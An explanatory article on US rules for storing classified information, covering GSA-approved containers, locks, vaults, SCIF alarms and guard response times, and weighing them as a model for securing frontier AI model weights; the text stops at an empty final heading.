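# Storing classified information in the United States: approved containers, alarms and response times, and whether they are a model for protecting AI model weights

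## What the storage rules are for and the terms they use

The United States government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security, and federal rules set out how holders of that information must store it. The rules combine a container or room that resists entry, an alarm or patrol that detects intruders, and people who must arrive within a set time after an alarm sounds. Agencies have used government-approved containers since 1954. In the last few years, people worried about the security of the files that make up advanced AI models have also taken an interest in this system, and one proposal copies its response times.

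### Levels, rules and the bodies that write them

President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, in December 2009. Under the order, an official classifies information at one of three levels, based on the harm to national security they would reasonably expect from its disclosure. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the expected damage.

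That leaves much to judgment. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lauren Harper calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and wants Congress to have a task force define it strictly. She also cites the last available government-wide count, for 2017, which reported 58,501 decisions to classify something for the first time and 49 million that carried an existing classification over into new material. The government has published no such count since, because the agencies' data were too poor to use. Many of the 49 million decisions were probably made on classified computer networks, so the figure is a poor guide to how much paper needs a safe.

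Nearly all of this rests on the president's authority. Harper names nuclear weapons information, covered by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as the most notable exception. A new president could therefore rewrite most of the system without Congress, but as of late summer 2026 nobody had replaced the 2009 order. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees classification across the government, still cited the order as its authority in its August 31, 2026 notice, *Standards for GSA Approved Security Equipment*.

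ISOO also writes the detailed directive that puts the order into practice. The directive is part 2001 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal agencies' rules. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) revised the whole directive in June 2010. One portion, *Safeguarding*, sets the permitted storage places and the response times. Lawyers and security officers usually cite the rules by section number, and section 2001.43 covers storage.

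The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that does much of the government's buying, writes the specifications for safes, locks and vault doors in consultation with the agencies that originate classified information. It also chairs the interagency committee that maintains the lists of qualifying products, and runs the supply channel through which agencies must buy nearly all of them. A safe or cabinet that has passed GSA's tests is called a GSA-approved security container. It keeps that status only while GSA's label is on the front, according to the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, a guide from the military office that gives technical advice on this equipment.

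Private companies that do classified work for the government follow part 117 of the same title. Its section on storage, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*, adopts part 2001's requirements for containers, rooms and response times by reference, and adds many rules on who may monitor a company's alarms and who may respond to them. The government agency that supervises a company's security must approve the storage, and must approve any alarm system before the company installs it.

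A further set of rules, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, governs the rooms where agencies keep sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to see. Such a room is called a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF. ICD 705 partly overlaps with the other rules. For example, it is one of the standards the supervising agency uses to judge a contractor's alarm.

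### Unattended material and where it may go

Under Section 2001.41, each holder of classified information must secure it in approved equipment or facilities whenever it is not under an authorized person's direct control. An analyst reading a Secret report at her desk has it under direct control. If she goes to lunch, she must either leave it with a colleague who is authorized to see it or lock it up. Companies must also check at the end of each working day that everyone has secured their classified material, unless work goes on around the clock.

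An authorized person must have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information. A colleague with a Top Secret clearance but no need to see a file is therefore unauthorized. The locks are meant to keep out that colleague as well as burglars and foreign spies, but they do very little to protect against someone who knows the combination and is authorized to open the drawer.

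Section 2001.43 allows three places for unattended Top Secret material:

- A GSA-approved security container.
- A vault, which is a room built to Federal Standard 832 and closed by an approved vault door.
- An open storage area, which is a room built to set standards in which papers and equipment may lie outside containers when nobody is there.

In closed storage, an office keeps all classified material in containers whenever the room is empty. In open storage, the material can stay out, which is convenient for large equipment or for a team that would otherwise spend an hour a day emptying and filling safes. The room itself must then protect the material, and its walls are usually much weaker than a vault's.

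For much of this material, the rules require a supplemental control in addition to the container or room. This can be a patrol that inspects the container at intervals, an intrusion detection system (sensors, a control unit and an alarm line that report an entry to a monitoring point) or, in some cases, Security-In-Depth. Security-In-Depth is an agency head's finding that the surroundings already have enough layers of protection, such as fences, badge checks, cameras and guards, to make it likely that somebody will stop or notice an intruder before he reaches the storage place. ISOO's notice of August 2026 confirms that the Top Secret controls apply to vaults as well as containers, although the regulation mentions only containers at that point.

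### Deter and detect

Section 2001.43(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations states the purpose of the storage rules. Holders must store classified information only under conditions designed to "deter and detect" unauthorized access, and this requirement does not mention preventing access.

The rules also use "deter" and "detect" elsewhere. An agency head who needs to depart from the standard measures may adopt alternatives based on a risk assessment, but they must still be enough to "reasonably deter and detect" loss or disclosure. Unless the departure is a temporary, one-off arrangement, the agency head must document it and send the description to ISOO. Companies must run a system to deter and detect anyone carrying classified material out without permission. The rules on mailing secrets follow a similar idea. A sender must wrap the material in two layers, each of which would give reasonable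 evidence of tampering. The second wrapper does little to stop a determined thief, but it helps the recipient tell if someone has opened the package.

The strength of a safe still matters under the rules. GSA tests containers against skilled attackers and measures how long they resist. Any container can eventually be broken into, and nothing in the regulation implies otherwise. A strong container deters thieves who are not prepared for a long job, and it gives the alarm time to detect a break-in and the guards time to respond.

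### Forced, covert and surreptitious entry

GSA's specifications classify break-ins by who would notice them afterward, which is the question to ask if the aim is detection.

Forced entry leaves evidence that anyone who uses the container will notice immediately. For example, if a thief opens a locked desk drawer with a crowbar, the owner will see the splintered wood the next morning.

A covert entry leaves traces that a trained inspector would see but an ordinary user would not notice during normal use. For example, if someone picks the lock on a front door and closes the door behind him, the family would notice nothing when they came home, but a locksmith who took the lock apart might find fresh scratches on the pins.

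Surreptitious entry leaves no evidence that even a trained inspector would find. For example, someone might watch a stranger dial the code on a suitcase, open it later while the stranger is asleep, read the letters inside and put them back, leaving no damage to discover.

GSA measures resistance to each kind of entry in man-minutes or man-hours, the total working time of all the attackers. Two people working together for five minutes use ten man-minutes. The ratings emphasize surreptitious entry over forced entry, which fits the purpose of the rules. In its current purchasing guide, GSA (2026) rates approved containers for classified papers at 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, and one of the two classes on sale, which it approves for Top Secret, has no forced-entry requirement.

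According to the DoD Lock Program, "surreptitious" entry included covert entry for products made before October 1990. A figure of 30 minutes against surreptitious entry for a cabinet of that age therefore can't be compared directly with 20 hours for a new one.

A container can be approved for Top Secret material without any rating against forced entry because an owner who notices a theft can limit the damage. If a foreign service steals the key to a military cipher and the owner finds the safe torn open, he changes the key that day, and the thief can read a few old messages at most. If the owner notices nothing, he goes on sending messages that his adversary can read, perhaps for years. Likewise, a general staff can redraw a stolen war plan, and handlers can move an exposed informant to safety, once they know of the theft. The rules for responding to a loss also depend on someone noticing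 it. Section 2001.48 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who knows of a possible loss to report it immediately, and the agency must then investigate, correct what went wrong and assess the damage. Staff must also change a lock's combination if an unauthorized person may have learned it.

The argument is weaker for secrets that cannot be changed, such as a warhead design. A thief can use the design whether or not guards saw him leave, and its owner can at best learn who has it and prepare accordingly. Detecting the theft afterward is therefore much less useful for such material, and stopping the thief before he gets away is more important.

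### Delay and response

Whether guards can stop a thief depends on a comparison of two times. An intruder is interrupted only if

delay remaining after detection > response time

The left side is the work the intruder still has to do when the alarm goes off, and the right side is the time responders need to reach him.

Delay helps guards catch an intruder only if it comes after detection. Suppose a thief needs 3 minutes to get through an office door and 10 minutes to open the cabinet behind it, and guards arrive 12 minutes after an alarm. If a sensor trips as soon as he attacks the door, he still has 13 minutes of work to do, and the guards arrive a minute before he finishes. With the same door, cabinet and guards but only a motion detector inside the room, the alarm starts when he has 10 minutes of work left, and he gets the papers two minutes before the guards arrive. A strong door may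 still deter him from trying, even if he would get through it before the alarm.

Two details reduce the defender's margin. First, the time a container resists entry has to be measured in clock time, but GSA's ratings are in man-minutes. If two people can work on a container at once, a rating of ten man-minutes may amount to only five minutes. Second, the regulations count response time from the alarm's annunciation, when the signal appears at the monitoring point, so they leave out any time the thief gains between the entry and the signal.

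Section 2001.43 sets response times by the level of the information and the kind of storage, without stating this inequality or adjusting for the rating of the particular container. An office can therefore comply fully and still have guards who would arrive too late to catch a fast and noisy thief. They would still discover the break-in, which satisfies "detect". Patrols are a clearer example, because the regulation accepts one every few hours for some storage, and such a patrol would interrupt a break-in only by luck.

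The inequality also does not help against an intruder who never sets off an alarm, because nobody will have called the responders.

### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, spend enormous sums on computing to produce them. The weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Some people therefore propose guarding the weights of the most capable models as governments guard state secrets, because a hostile state could gain in one theft what would otherwise take it years of work. The idea has spread beyond researchers. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a presidential directive of June 2026 orders agencies to guard frontier models,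 and the data centers that power them, from foreign adversaries. In one respect weights are closer to the warhead design than to the cipher key, because a developer who discovers a theft cannot change the thief's copy.

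## Approved containers, locks and vaults

Whether guards arrive in time depends partly on how long the container holds out, and GSA's ratings are the official figures for that. GSA approves two classes of container for classified material, Class 5 and Class 6, and a Class 5 variant for weapons. GSA gives these minimum resistance times in its June 2026 purchasing guide:

| Class | Main use | Surreptitious entry | Covert entry | Forced entry |
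|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 | Material up to Top Secret; also cash, drugs and jewels | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | 10 man-minutes |
| Class 6 | Material up to Top Secret | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | No requirement |
| Class 5W | Weapons | None given | None given | 10 man-minutes |

The Class 5 and Class 6 ratings differ only in that Class 6 does not cover forced entry. A Class 6 cabinet may be fairly sturdy, but its maker does not have to prove it. The choice between them can also depend on size and number of drawers. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, Class 5 filing cabinets come only in legal size with two or four drawers, while Class 6 cabinets come in legal or letter size with one, two, four or five. An office that wants five drawers therefore has to use a Class 6 cabinet.

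Class 5W has only a forced-entry rating because a rifle cannot be copied and put back, and a count would reveal a theft. GSA's *AA-F-358J*, an earlier edition of the filing cabinet specification, required makers to label Class 5W cabinets as not intended for national security information.

### How a product earns its rating

A maker starts from a federal specification, which sets out how the product must be built and which tests it must pass. The specification for ordinary filing cabinets, AA-F-358, dates from 1956. MBA USA's *The Latest Revision of AA-F-358*, a newsletter from a company that trains safe technicians, describes the current edition, K, which GSA released in February 2023. Edition K added a Class 5 cabinet for use aboard ships and put the year of manufacture on the outside label. Related specifications cover map cabinets (AA-F-363), weapons cabinets (AA-C-2859), cabinets for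 computers (AA-C-2786) and vault doors (AA-D-600). The DoD Lock Program's *Federal Specifications and Qualified Products Lists (QPL)* gives the current edition of each.

An older edition of the filing cabinet specification, *AA-F-358H*, describes how a cabinet gets approved. The maker needs GSA's written permission to submit a sample, which it then sends with construction drawings to a laboratory that GSA has chosen. The maker pays for the testing but may not watch it. If the sample fails, the maker may examine it and learn why, as far as security allows, but GSA will consider a second attempt only after the maker changes the design. The resistance times for Class 5 and Class 6 are the same in edition K, though details of the tests may have changed.

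If the sample passes, GSA adds the product to a qualified products list, and only makers on these lists may sell approved equipment. Nine makers were listed in June 2026. GSA's *Federal Qualified Products List of Products Qualified Under Federal Specification AA-C-2786* (2026), which covers computer cabinets, carries a notice that a listing is not a government endorsement and that the maker must still comply with the specification. After listing, the maker needs GSA's written consent to change the construction, and inspectors retest the product using samples from regular production.

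Some tests in AA-F-358H cover wear and accidents. A machine opens and closes a loaded drawer 50,000 times, and testers work the locking mechanism 10,000 times. They also drop a loaded cabinet 30 feet onto concrete. The cabinet fails if the papers come out or if anyone could reach them without further force.

The entry tests then follow these rules:

- The testers may study the cabinet and its construction beforehand, and may try as many methods as they like.
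- No more than two people may work on the cabinet at once, with at most 150 pounds of tools.
- For surreptitious entry, the weight is the only limit on tools. For covert entry, testers may use ordinary commercial drills and small gas torches that fit in two bags. For forced entry, they may use only tools without power.
- The clock starts when they pick up their equipment and stops only for rest and safety precautions. Changing or repairing a tool uses up time.
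- The cabinet fails if anyone opens a drawer, or makes a hole through which material could come out, before the rated time is up.

The cabinet must also withstand 20 man-hours of attempts to work out the combination from radiographs of the lock, which are images like hospital X-rays.

Other requirements make tampering easier to see. The paint must have a texture that makes repairs hard to hide, and nobody should be able to remove a label without destroying it.

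### What the figures are worth

The 20 man-hours of protection against surreptitious entry are ample for most offices. Two people who could divide the work perfectly would need ten hours, about as long as an office stands empty overnight. They would probably take longer, because two people can't easily share one dial.

The 30 man-minutes against covert entry are a much weaker protection. If two people can share the work, they need only 15 minutes, and they may then be able to repair the damage well enough that the user notices nothing. An inspector who looked would still find the traces. The Commerce Department's *GSA-Approved Security Containers*, guidance for its staff, requires the person in charge of a container to inspect it whenever someone changes the combination and when the container passes to someone else. Staff change the combination every two years if nothing else prompts a change.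 Traces of a covert entry could therefore remain for up to two years before anyone has a duty to look for them, and the person who looks may not have an inspector's training. This is one reason the rules require an alarm or patrol with many containers.

A rating is also a minimum time measured under test conditions, and a real break-in could take more or less time. Most burglars would be slower than the testers, who have studied the construction and know their tools. A thief who brings a power saw to a filing cabinet might be quicker, since AA-F-358H excludes powered tools from the forced-entry test. The test also does not cover three or four thieves working together, or the use of explosives. The 150-pound limit suits a break-in by two people on foot, but a gang with a truck could bring much more.

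Containers with the same rating can also have passed different tests. Class 5 filing cabinets and computer cabinets are both rated to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes. GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5* (2004) does not restrict forced-entry testers to unpowered tools, and it allows commercial drills in the entry tests. A computer cabinet tested on those terms would be stronger than a filing cabinet with the same numbers on its label. GSA replaced the 2004 document in 2020, so this difference may no longer exist.

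GSA continues to test listed products as break-in techniques improve. Under the 2004 specification, it must take a cabinet off the list if somebody develops a way in that affects its security. The maker then has to change the design and have it tested again. Outsiders, including buyers, cannot fully check how well this works because GSA keeps some of its test methods secret. In *Door Vault Security*, for example, GSA reserves the right to test vault doors against standards "privileged to the Government". The secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the standards would help burglars.

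In September 2017, GSA removed the manufacturer Fedsafes from the filing cabinet list. According to the DoD Lock Program, its Class 5 cabinet had given inconsistent results in periodic retests, and the company had not adequately fixed the problem. GSA did not withdraw approval from cabinets already sold, as it confirmed in a January 2021 letter, so their owners can still use them for Top Secret material. The retests caught the problem and stopped new sales, but some cabinets still in use may not resist entry for the times on their labels.

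### The lock

Resistance to surreptitious entry depends largely on the lock. In a traditional combination lock, the dial turns a set of wheels, each with a notch in its edge. Dialing the right numbers lines up the notches and frees the bolt. Because the wheels touch other parts, a skilled person can sometimes learn where the notches are by turning the dial. Locksmiths call this manipulation, and it is the standard example of surreptitious entry in AA-F-358H because it damages nothing.

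GSA now requires nearly all approved containers to have a lock that meets a separate specification, FF-L-2740, for electromechanical combination locks. GSA's *FF-L-2740B*, the edition dated June 2011, refers to federal standards for cryptographic hashing and digital signatures, which a lock made of metal wheels would not need. GSA's June 2026 guide names two products that comply:

- The Kaba Mas X-10 shows the numbers on a digital display. It has no battery, because turning the knob generates the power.
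- The Sargent and Greenleaf 2740B has marks and numbers on its dial and runs on batteries. It can also connect to a network to some extent.

These locks replaced mechanical ones, most likely because someone manipulating or radiographing a mechanical lock can learn its combination from the feel or shape of its wheels. An electronic lock does not have to reveal its combination this way. The ratings of older containers fit this explanation. The DoD Lock Program rates the four pre-1990 classes that GSA has dropped at only 20 or 30 minutes against surreptitious entry, compared with 20 hours for containers made since 1990. Part of that increase comes from the 1990 change in definitions.

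GSA still accepts a mechanical lock on field safes, which are small Class 6 containers with carrying handles. AA-F-358H requires the lock on every size of cabinet to resist surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours, so a good mechanical lock can pass the same test. Troops in the field probably benefit more from a lock with no electronics than an office would.

An old lock can stay in use as long as it works and the container still has its GSA label. Once the lock wears out, its replacement must comply with FF-L-2740B. An office may therefore have one cabinet with a modern lock and another with a dial from the 1980s, both approved for the same material.

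A good lock doesn't help if someone can guess or find the combination. MBA USA's *Government (GSA) Security Downloads* lists a 2026 ISOO notice that prohibits using "combination translator" applications to generate combinations for classified storage, presumably because an app might keep or share the combinations it produces.

### Vault doors and vault walls

A vault's door has a rating, and its walls follow separate rules. GSA's figures for Class 5 equipment also cover vault doors. GSA sells the doors in versions for ordinary vaults, armories and places that need protection against bullets. Its tests for vault doors include a ballistic test and a check that the escape device works if someone is shut inside.

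Those figures don't apply to the walls, floor and ceiling. Federal Standard 832 covers how those are built. A thief can cut through a wall instead of going through the door, so the room delays a thief only as long as its weakest side does. A room with thin walls would provide very little delay, even with a Class 5 door and an excellent lock.

GSA's *Modular Vault Systems*, the specification for vaults assembled from ready-made panels, defines a vault as a six-sided structure that gives at least 15 minutes of protection against an attack with tools. This figure is only weakly comparable with the door's 10 man-minutes, because the two tests use different units and different attacks. The specification tests the panels against forced entry, which is sensible for a wall. Somebody can manipulate a lock and leave the door as it was, but it would be hard to cut a hole in a wall without leaving a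 trace that an inspector could find.

A larger room built to vault standards can use the same door, but it has more wall, floor and ceiling to build and watch, and all of it has to be equally strong.

### Labels, repairs and the end of approval

New filing cabinets, weapons containers and vault doors have red GSA labels, and new computer cabinets have blue ones. Containers made before October 1990 have silver labels with black lettering. A container that loses its label also loses its approval, but an authorized inspector can restore the approval by examining the container and attaching a recertification label. GSA accepts a vault door that is missing its other labels as long as it still has the main approval label and has not been damaged or modified.

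The label on an approved container is evidence that nobody has altered the container since its design passed the tests. A user can't see whether somebody has drilled a cabinet and repaired it badly. For the same reason, any modification outside the approved design, even a hole drilled for a cable, ends the approval, and the labels have to come off.

Technicians who open or repair containers must follow Federal Standard 809. GSA's *FED-STD-809D*, since replaced by edition E, warns that some of the methods can endanger the technician and the office, and that the container may have to be moved somewhere safer first. If a technician does not follow the standard, GSA does not consider the container restored to its original strength.

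The most common reason to force a container open may be that somebody has forgotten the combination. The office then has to protect the contents some other way until a technician repairs the container and an inspector recertifies it. To avoid this, military offices record each combination on a standard form.

GSA's rules also restrict the reuse of old containers. Its contracts prohibit the sale of used or refurbished containers, and a 2012 ISOO notice prohibits storing classified information in a reconditioned container. An agency must remove the label from a container before sending it to the military's disposal service. Another office can take over the container only after an inspector has approved and relabeled it.

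Two rules have removed whole groups of containers from use. The first has required GSA-approved equipment for all classified information since October 1, 2012. In August 2012, the military office that supervised contractors told them by letter that they could not use other containers after that date. GSA still tells anyone with classified material in an unapproved container to move it immediately, in its 2026 guide. That may be a standard warning, or GSA may suspect that a few such containers are still in use.

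The second rule concerns the black-label equipment. ISOO Notice 2021-01, of June 2021, withdraws approval in stages, and Notice 2022-03 gave vault doors more time:

| Black-label equipment | Years made | End of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Class 2 filing cabinets | 1954–1970 | October 1, 2024 |
| Class 3 and 4 filing cabinets | 1956–1968 | October 1, 2025 |
| Class 1, 5 and 6 filing cabinets; Class 5 map cabinets | 1963–1989 | October 1, 2028 |
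| Class 5 and 6 vault doors | 1963–1989 | October 1, 2035 |

GSA's reasons for ending the approvals are age, a shortage of parts and security concerns. As of October 2026, Classes 2, 3 and 4 have lost approval, and the remaining cabinets will lose it in two years. A vault door from 1963 could still be in approved use 72 years later. ISOO probably allowed longer for doors because removing one from a vault wall is much harder than wheeling away a cabinet.

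Inspectors can't recertify or relabel a black-label container, and nobody may repair one after a forced opening, so an office that forgets the combination must replace the container. GSA's suppliers make containers to order, and the Commerce Department tells its offices to allow at least 90 days for delivery. It also suggests that they review their classified papers for anything they can declassify or destroy, since they may then not need a new safe.

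### Cabinets for running computers

Filing cabinets do not suit computers that have to stay on. An Information Processing System cabinet, or IPS cabinet, lets staff lock up classified equipment while it runs. It is a Class 5 container with one or two hinged doors, a combination lock, protected openings for cables, and a cooling system. It may hold computers, electronic storage media and communication devices. It may not hold classified papers, and a notice to that effect is part of the label. GSA's 2004 specification set limits and requirements that affect what fits inside:

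- **Size.** A cabinet with a single door had to have at least one dimension of 30 inches or less. The maker had to submit each new size to GSA for evaluation and testing.
- **Weight.** The cabinet could weigh at most 250 pounds for each square foot of its base, presumably to spare the floor. The limit did not include the equipment inside.
- **Power.** If the cabinet had a separate opening for power lines, it could be at most one inch across. The specification did not set a maximum electrical load.
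- **Cooling.** The cabinet could use vents, fans or its own air conditioner. The buyer had to specify the cooling according to the power the equipment used and the temperature it could tolerate.

The vents and cable openings had to be as hard to get through as the rest of the cabinet. This makes cooling difficult, because a computer needs plenty of air and an opening that lets in air might also let in a tool.

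The products on sale are small. GSA's data sheet *Class 5* describes a standard IPS cabinet with 13 rack units of space, which fits equipment just under 23 inches tall, about a third of the height of a full-size server rack. The cabinet measures up to 34 inches high, 26 wide and 46 deep, and weighs about 1,080 pounds when shipped. Each fan moves at least 105 cubic feet of air a minute. *IPS Comsec Safe*, a page from Brown Safe, one of the approved makers, describes a similar product with two fans, an air filter and six half-inch openings for power and data cables.

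The fans give a rough idea of how much power the equipment could use, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. For air at room temperature,

heat removed in watts ≈ 0.57 × airflow in cubic feet per minute × temperature rise in °C

Two fans that each move 105 cubic feet of air a minute would therefore remove about 1,200 watts of heat if the air warmed by 10 °C on its way through. That is enough for a few modest servers, but not for a rack of AI hardware. A filter or a cramped cabinet would reduce the airflow, and more fans or an air conditioner would increase the cooling capacity.

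A buyer who needs something larger can ask for a special size. The DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Container Ordering Information* says customers may order one directly from the manufacturer if GSA's supply channel does not offer it. GSA's June 2026 guide is stricter and requires an exemption, which GSA considers case by case.

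## Alarms and the people who answer them

Guards generally need an alarm to interrupt a break-in, since a patrol every few hours would rarely catch a thief at work. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, favors an alarm over checks every four hours for many rooms where classified material is stored in the open, because an alarm lets guards detect an entry and respond immediately. The checks may still be adequate if a risk assessment supports them.

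The Department of Defense's *Information Security Program Regulation* (1995), a proposed rule, divides an alarm system's work into detection, communication, assessment and response. It treats all four as equally important, since a sensor is useless if the communication line fails or nobody responds. The first two steps depend on equipment.

### Sensors

Intelligence agencies follow the SCIF alarm rules in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The alarm must be on whenever the SCIF is empty. Each door in the outer wall needs a motion sensor and a switch that trips when the door opens. Motion sensors must also cover other places where somebody could reasonably get in, including walls shared with less protected rooms. Emergency exits stay alarmed around the clock.

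Staff have to test the system twice a year. A door switch must trigger the alarm before the door has opened by more than its own thickness. To test a motion sensor, somebody takes four steps at a slow walk, stops for a few seconds and takes four more, and repeats this around the room from different directions. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. That threshold is probably high enough, because a thief has to cross the room, work on the container and leave again, which gives the sensor many chances to detect him.

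Section 117.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets a simpler rule for companies. They need magnetic contacts on outside doors and accessible windows, and motion detectors on the paths an intruder would probably take from there to the classified material. They may not attach contacts or vibration detectors to the approved container, so the alarm detects a person in the room but not someone opening the container. During working hours, when the room's sensors are off, only the lock and the other people in the office protect against a dishonest colleague.

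A broken sensor in a SCIF must set off a continuous alarm until somebody investigates, so that nobody relies on it. A more ordinary failure is that the last person out forgets to turn the system on. The specifications require staff to record who turns the system on or off, and to report each failure to turn it on or off to the SCIF's security manager. At a company, any delay that lets people leave without setting off the alarm must end before they leave the immediate area, so that the room is never empty with the alarm off.

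### The control unit and the line

The sensors send their signals to a control unit, which passes them on to the monitoring station. The unit must be inside the SCIF, where an intruder can't reach it without passing the sensors, and only SCIF staff may switch the system on or off. The first employee to arrive each morning also has to pass the sensors to reach the unit, so the system may delay the alarm from the main door for up to 30 seconds. Opening the unit's cover also triggers an alarm, even in the daytime.

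The monitoring station must be able to see when someone puts the system into maintenance or switches off an individual sensor, which makes it harder for a dishonest technician to leave a sensor off unnoticed. The system must also have 24 hours of backup power, compared with four hours in the Defense Department's 1995 proposal. A power cut need not set off an alarm, but the station must receive a warning that the power source has changed.

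An intruder could block the signals from every sensor at once by cutting the line that carries them out of the building. The SCIF specifications require certified encryption on this line, which makes it hard to send the station a false message that all is well. Companies need a supervised line, which equipment checks for signs of tampering or malfunction. If none is available, they must send the signal by two independent routes, with the approval of the agency that supervises their security.

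Supervision shows only that the line has failed, so the operator still has to decide whether the cause is a thief or a fault in the telephone network. A second route helps the operator tell the difference. In advice on commercial alarms, the testing company UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories) treats the loss of one route as a likely network fault if the other still works. If both fail at nearly the same time, that strongly suggests an attack. The SCIF specifications allow a second route so that not every failure lasting less than five minutes has to be investigated.

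If the alarm system fails completely, staff with access to the SCIF's intelligence must occupy the SCIF until the system works again, or guards must watch the outside continuously. A technician has to start repairs within four hours of a trouble signal or a request for service. These requirements are expensive to meet, which gives the office a good reason to maintain the equipment.

### The monitoring station

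When the signal arrives, the monitoring station must identify the alarm system with both a sound and a visible sign. An operator then assesses the signal and sends the responders. The operator may know only that a motion sensor has tripped in a particular room. Cameras might show what tripped it, but a spy could also use them to see into the room. The specifications prohibit alarm systems with video or audio monitoring in a SCIF unless the official who approves the SCIF agrees and there are countermeasures.

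The SCIF rules require operators to treat each alarm as an unauthorized entry until somebody has resolved it. Frequent false alarms from a draft or a faulty wire make this harder. The specifications therefore allow only one false alarm in 30 days for each separately controlled section of the system. If a section has more, the office must arrange a technical evaluation, then fix and document the cause.

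This limit covers only alarms caused by changes in the environment, faulty equipment or electrical disturbances. An alarm does not seem to count if an employee forgets to switch the system off and sets off the motion sensor. The 1995 proposal had the same limit but also counted "nuisance" alarms, in which a sensor works properly and reacts to something other than an intrusion. The broader definition seems better for judging the effect on guards, who make a wasted trip whether the cause is a loose wire or a forgetful employee.

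### What the response times measure

eCFR's *Storage*, the government's online text of section 2001.43 as of July 2026, has three response times:

- 5 minutes for Top Secret material in an open storage area without Security-In-Depth.
- 15 minutes for other Top Secret storage that relies on an alarm.
- 30 minutes for Secret material when an alarm is the supplemental control.

Under the 5-, 15- and 30-minute rules, responders must arrive within that time after "the alarm annunciation", so the time the operator spends assessing the alarm counts toward the limit. If the operator takes two minutes to look at the signal and call the guards, the guards have 13 minutes left under the 15-minute rule and 3 under the 5-minute rule. In practice, the 5-minute rule probably requires guards on the site or very close to it.

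The 15-minute response limit starts when the system sends the alarm, so it excludes any time the thief had before then. Suppose a thief spends ten minutes on a locked door and opens it at 10 p.m., and the system sends the alarm 30 seconds later. Guards who arrive at 10:15 have responded in 14.5 minutes, which is within the limit, but the thief has had 25 minutes, 15 of them inside the room.

The guards may also arrive and be unable to stop the thief. They may not have a key. If he is still inside, they can keep him there as long as they can watch every exit. If he left at 10:14 through a door that closes behind him, they may find nothing wrong.

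### Response times for SCIFs

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center gives the same 5-minute and 15-minute response times for SCIFs in the United States, citing the Code of Federal Regulations. *ICS 705-1*, the intelligence agencies' standard underlying the specifications, allows lighter walls and longer response times with Security-In-Depth. The specifications set the maximum at 15 minutes, and SCIFs have no equivalent of the 30-minute response time for Secret material.

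The specifications also set times for SCIFs abroad that do not come under an ambassador's authority:

| Location | Closed storage | Open storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with Security-In-Depth | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| United States, without Security-In-Depth | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Abroad, not under an ambassador | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

Security-In-Depth is compulsory abroad, but it doesn't extend the response time allowed for open storage as it does in the United States. The specifications discourage open storage in the more dangerous countries. It should generally happen there only if cleared Americans are on the site day and night or people with access to the intelligence are always in the SCIF. Guards can respond within five minutes much more easily under those conditions. The 5-minute limit also applies to SCIFs abroad that operate around the clock, where guards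 may be coming to help the staff, and to guards protecting some parked aircraft carrying intelligence material.

The first guards to arrive may not be allowed to see what is inside, so someone with access to the SCIF's intelligence must also come within 60 minutes of the alarm, or within another time that the approving official sets. Before the guards leave, that person inspects the inside, tries to find the cause and resets the system, which is not allowed to reset itself. The inspection catches some break-ins that guards outside would miss, although after a surreptitious entry the alarm would be the only evidence.

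These rules may have changed, but the 5-minute and 15-minute times probably still apply. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's alert for landlords and contractors, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) reported the largest update to the SCIF standards since 2010. They described new shielding against radio signals and faster responses to radio security incidents, but did not mention any change in how quickly guards must answer a burglar alarm. The copy of ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had posted by November 2025 still had the 2010 text with a technical amendment.

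### How companies meet the rules

A company that stores classified material usually has no government guard force nearby, so it must buy or build its own alarms, monitoring and response under the conditions in section 117.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It can run its own monitoring station, use a commercial station that also serves other customers, or use one of several other approved types. The operators need Secret clearances, and a U.S. citizen eligible for access to Secret information must supervise the station continuously.

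According to Security Systems News' *UL 2050 rules*, an alarm company that wants a clearance for a commercial station has to ask the contractor to start the process with a contract form, and it should allow about 90 days.

Most of the technical detail is in UL 2050, a standard for alarms that protect classified material at contractors' sites. According to UL's *National Industrial Security System Certification*, UL developed the standard with federal security agencies and certifies alarm systems and monitoring stations separately. In *NISPOM RULE Video Series #4*, a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency video, Gillis and Yun (2021) say the standard covers how companies monitor, investigate, service and operate these alarms. UL releases it only to people who need it in their normal work and can look after it for their organization. Outsiders can therefore read the response times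 in the regulation but can't readily check how UL 2050 applies them.

A company uses a certificate to prove that it complies. A nationally recognized testing laboratory, such as UL, approves an alarm company, which installs the system and gives the customer the laboratory's certificate. The laboratory then inspects a sample of installations, so an office may have a certificate because other work by the same alarm company passed, even if no inspector from the laboratory has visited that office.

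Certificates last from one to five years and record which government manual required the alarm (UL, 2019). The later edition of UL's instructions, *National industrial security system certificate request* (2024), includes ICS 705-1 among these manuals. A five-year certificate can outlast the arrangements behind it. For example, if a guard company closed its nearest branch in the second year, the alarm would still work, but the guards would have farther to drive.

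### Who comes, and what they do

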